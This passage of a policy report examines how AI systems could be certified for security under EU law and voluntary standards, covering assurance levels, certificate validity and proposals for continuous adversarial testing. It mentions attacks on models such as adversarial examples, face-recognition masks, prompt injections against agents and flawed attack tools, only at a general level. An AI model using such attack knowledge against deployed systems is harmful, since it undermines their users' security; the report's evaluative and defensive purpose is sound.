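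ENISA has looked into whether certifying AI is feasible, but no scheme has followed. The European Commission's questions and answers on the 2026 cybersecurity package list certification projects for digital identity wallets, managed security services, cloud services and 5G networks, but none for AI.

Article 42 of the AI Act links it to the Cybersecurity Act. If a high-risk system has a European cybersecurity certificate, authorities presume that it meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but only so far as the certificate covers them. An EUCC certificate for a gate's database and update mechanism wouldn't show whether the gate resists masks. Casarosa's *Cybersecurity certification of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) criticised the draft AI Act as a missed opportunity to coordinate the two laws. The final Act includes the link, but there is still no European certification scheme for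 AI.

### The proposed new Cybersecurity Act

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace the Cybersecurity Act of 2019. In *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), the Commission concedes that certification has stalled, with the first scheme taking nearly five years to adopt. Under the proposal, ENISA would normally have twelve months to draft a scheme once the Commission requests one. Certification would stay voluntary unless another law required it, and a certificate could count as evidence of compliance with other laws that allow it. In July, while negotiations were still under way, BusinessEurope, a federation of business associations, welcomed both provisions in its *Cybersecurity Act II Position Paper* (2026).

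The proposal keeps three assurance levels:

- At "basic", evaluators at least review the technical documents, and a scheme may let the developer do this itself.
- At "substantial", they also look for publicly known vulnerabilities and test whether the security controls work. The aim is to stop attackers with limited skills and resources.
- At "high", they also assess resistance to skilled attackers, with penetration testing (attempts to break in) where relevant.

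Learned models fit these levels badly. A proficient attacker can fool an ordinary image classifier in an afternoon, so the classifier might fail even at "substantial", a level meant to exclude only fairly weak attackers. The proposal also says certification should aim to verify that products contain no known exploitable vulnerabilities. If adversarial examples count as vulnerabilities, that would rule out every image classifier on RobustBench. A scheme for AI would have to accept some successful attacks, as smart-card evaluators already do.

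The proposal's certification rules don't mention attacks on AI models, although the Commission could add security objectives later without a new law. Each scheme would have to set its own requirements and evaluation methods, so a future AI scheme could specify attacks, attack budgets and pass marks. ENISA would still have to write that scheme, and nobody has asked it to yet.

### Standards and certificates outside EU law

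ISO/IEC 24029 is a series of international standards on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of methods for assessing robustness, and Part 2 (2023) explains how to choose and use formal methods, such as the provers that compute robustness certificates. The series describes how to assess robustness but doesn't set a level that a product must reach.

The NIST report on adversarial machine learning (AI 100-2) defines and classifies attacks and defences, so that developers and evaluators can agree on what they mean by terms such as "evasion" and "poisoning". It is useful for writing a threat model but not for deciding whether a product meets one, because it is voluntary guidance with no certificate or pass mark.

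Other schemes certify an organisation's procedures. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, such as assigning responsibility and assessing risks. An accredited body can certify a company against it. The certificate shows that the company manages its AI in an orderly way, but its models may still fail under attack. The proposed Cybersecurity Act would add European certificates for an organisation's "cyber posture", its general ability to prevent and handle incidents.

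Germany's AIC4 criteria deal more directly with the model's behaviour. The federal cybersecurity office published them in 2021 for cloud-based AI services. Providers have to assess threats, test their models against attacks and respond to the weaknesses they find, and an independent auditor reports on whether they do. The provider largely decides which attacks to test and what results are acceptable. The auditor's report is therefore good evidence that the provider tested the model, but much weaker evidence that the model withstood a strong attack.

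AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines the two approaches. Auditors check the company's procedures, and outside testers attack the agent with adversarial inputs such as prompt injections. The testers must repeat the attacks about every three months. This keeps the certificate much more up to date than a single test would, but each round still depends on which attacks the testers know and how hard they try.

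A buyer can easily confuse these documents because all of them may appear on a data sheet under "AI security". It would help to ask whether anyone outside the company attacked the exact version on sale, and what happened, since an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show either.

### How a certificate ages

A certificate can stop being accurate because the product changes or because somebody finds a new attack. Certification schemes treat these cases separately.

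| Scheme | Longest validity | After a change to the product | After a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act certificates | five years for regulated products, four for listed uses | issuing body decides whether the change needs a new assessment | issuing body can suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate |
| EUCC | normally five years | short report for a minor change, re-evaluation for a major one | certification body can reassess the unchanged product or withdraw the certificate |
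| Proposed Cybersecurity Act | set by each scheme | set by each scheme | holder must report the weakness, and the issuing body assesses its effect |

The periods for AI Act certificates come from the European Commission's *Article 44*. The issuing body can extend a certificate for further periods of the same length only after another assessment, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 44 Certificates*. The July 2026 regulation didn't postpone this article, so the rules on certificates already apply, but the requirements they are supposed to cover do not yet.

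Four years is a long time for a certificate to cover a model whose robustness has been tested only by attacking it. The figure that MetaSecAlign's developers reported was out of date within three months, when a four-year certificate quoting it could still have had more than three and a half years to run. The four-year period is therefore only an upper limit, and until the certificate expires, its accuracy depends on someone noticing new attacks and reporting them.

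To handle new attacks, the proposed Cybersecurity Act relies heavily on certificate holders, who would have to tell the issuing body about any weakness they later detect that is likely to affect the certificate. A developer who never attacks the product again has little to report, so this duty gives developers an incentive not to look for weaknesses. Smart-card laboratories partly avoid this problem because they keep studying new attacks for their other customers. No comparable group of laboratories yet exists for learned models.

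Withdrawing a model's certificate is also harder, because the manufacturer may have no patch for a better attack on a face-recognition network. The issuing body would then have to either withdraw the certificate from gates already in use or leave it in place knowing that it overstates their security.

Restricting the certificate may often be the better choice. For example, the body could limit it to gates where a guard can see people's faces and would notice a large printed mask. The AI Act allows such restrictions, and the proposed Cybersecurity Act would require each scheme to have rules for reducing a certificate's scope.

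Frequent retraining could also make a certificate hard to keep. Under the EUCC, a developer who makes a minor change, such as correcting a spelling mistake in a menu, can usually keep the certificate with little extra work. ENISA publishes guidelines with examples of minor and major changes. Retraining would presumably be major, because it can alter the model's answer to any input. A spam filter retrained every week would then need fifty-two evaluations a year, which is impractical if each takes person-months of work.

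The AI Act has a partial solution for systems that keep learning after sale. If the developer described the changes in advance and the first assessment covered them, they don't count as a substantial modification and don't require a new assessment. This works if the developer can state what will stay the same, such as a minimum accuracy on a fixed test set. But a developer can hardly promise that the model will resist new attacks after its weights have changed.

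Robustness certificates behave in almost the opposite way. They remain valid when new attacks appear within the threat model, but not when the model's weights change. Recomputing the proofs takes only computing time, however, and can start as soon as training ends. For a product with frequent updates, this could be an advantage over tests that need human experts.

### Certifying data, training and model separately

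*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes a certification scheme for machine-learning models. Conventional schemes specify the property to certify, the target that should have it, and the way to collect evidence. The proposed scheme would specify these separately for the training data, the training process and the finished model.

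Anisetti and colleagues argue that the definition of a model's robustness must include how the evaluator creates the adversarial examples, because the result depends so much on the test. In conventional certification, an authority can define a property such as confidentiality first and decide later how to test it.

The example is a malware detector, a deep network that uses a computer's performance data to identify malicious software. The property tested is "robustness against inference-time attacks", meaning attacks that alter the data given to the finished model. The evaluators disguise malware and measure recall, the share of malicious samples that the detector catches.

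| Part examined | Requirement | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | no poisoned samples | none found | pass |
| Training process | randomized smoothing and adversarial training | neither used | fail |
| Finished model | recall above 0.95 on adversarial samples | recall of 0 | fail |

The detector missed every disguised sample. Anisetti and colleagues say that the failed process check explains the failed model check, and that a buyer learns more from three results than from one. The explanation is plausible, since a network with no adversarial training usually does very badly under attack. But Anisetti and colleagues don't report training a second detector with the missing techniques, so the example doesn't show that those techniques would have fixed the problem.

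The process check could also give misleading results. Thermometer encoding, which did badly under a stronger attack, would have met the requirement for adversarial training. The leading networks on RobustBench would fail the requirement for randomized smoothing, although they are among the most robust available. Requiring particular techniques means predicting which ones work, and the history of defences suggests that this is difficult.

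The model's pass mark depends only on recall, so a detector that labelled every program malicious would have a recall of 1 and pass. The scheme would need a separate limit on false alarms, just as PROSAC needs a separate requirement for accuracy. Passing the data check shows only that one tool found no poisoned samples.

The scheme's greatest danger is in how it would award certificates. Anisetti and colleagues allow an authority either to combine the three results under fixed rules or to issue a certificate for each part that passes. In the example, all three parts share the top-level property "robustness against inference-time attacks". The supplier could therefore receive a certificate under that heading for its training data, while the detector caught none of the disguised malware. An authority could prevent this by using "robustness" in a certificate's title only if the finished model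 had passed.

Even so, the division saves work when a developer retrains the model on the same data, because the evaluators can keep the result for the data and repeat only the other two checks. Anisetti and colleagues note that certification has to keep up with changes to a model, but they leave the details, and how to certify products that contain several models, to later work.

### Other proposals for the content of a certificate

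A certificate could state the threat model, attacks and effort used to measure robustness. For an image classifier, it might read: "58% robust accuracy on 10,000 secret test images, white-box attacker, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, AutoAttack followed by 80 hours of adaptive attacks by two specialists." Readers could then see that the 58% figure doesn't cover stickers or masks, and a researcher who reduced the accuracy to 40% could show exactly what had changed. The proposed Cybersecurity Act already requires certificates to refer to the specifications and procedures they rely on, although evaluators could keep a specification confidential if publishing it would endanger certified products.

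The main objection is that most buyers couldn't interpret such a sentence. They wanted the evaluator's judgement, but with a list of norms and attack names they would have to judge for themselves. A purchasing officer might reasonably conclude that 80 hours is a lot. But insurers, regulators and security consultants could use the details, and it is hard to see how anyone could check a robustness claim without them.

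Certification bodies could also require adaptive attacks. This seems almost unavoidable for a new or unusual defence, because tests with fixed attacks have so often overestimated the robustness of such defences. However, two laboratories may get different results for the same model. One might think of averaging gradients over 20,000 random points and the other might not, and the developer would prefer the second laboratory. A scheme could reduce the difference by requiring a fixed list of attacks as a minimum, plus a set amount of adaptive work.

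Another proposal is to qualify the attack tools, as aircraft developers already have to do for software tools whose output they rely on without checking. Before testing a product, a laboratory would run its attack tool on several models with known weaknesses, and could use the tool only if it found nearly all of those weaknesses. This would catch gross errors, such as using the weak implementation of APGD that AttackBench exposed. But it wouldn't show that the tool works on a new defence. RobustBench's automatic warning missed the problem with MeanSparse, and a qualification test based on older models would probably have missed it too.

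Continuous testing would replace the single evaluation with regular attacks for as long as the certificate lasts. AI agents have made this much cheaper. At 2025 prices, a monthly automated attack on an image defence would have cost at most about $45 a year, and the same budget should buy better attacks each year. An independent body would have to run the tests, since the developer has little reason to look for failures.

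Buyers use certificates to make long-term decisions, so frequent changes to the certified figure are a problem. A hospital that buys a scanner for ten years can't replace it whenever an agent finds a better attack, and a public tender can't easily depend on a figure that may change next month. A scheme could publish the current figure and withdraw the certificate only if the figure fell below a preset level. The hospital would then know that the margin was shrinking, although a better scanner might not be available.
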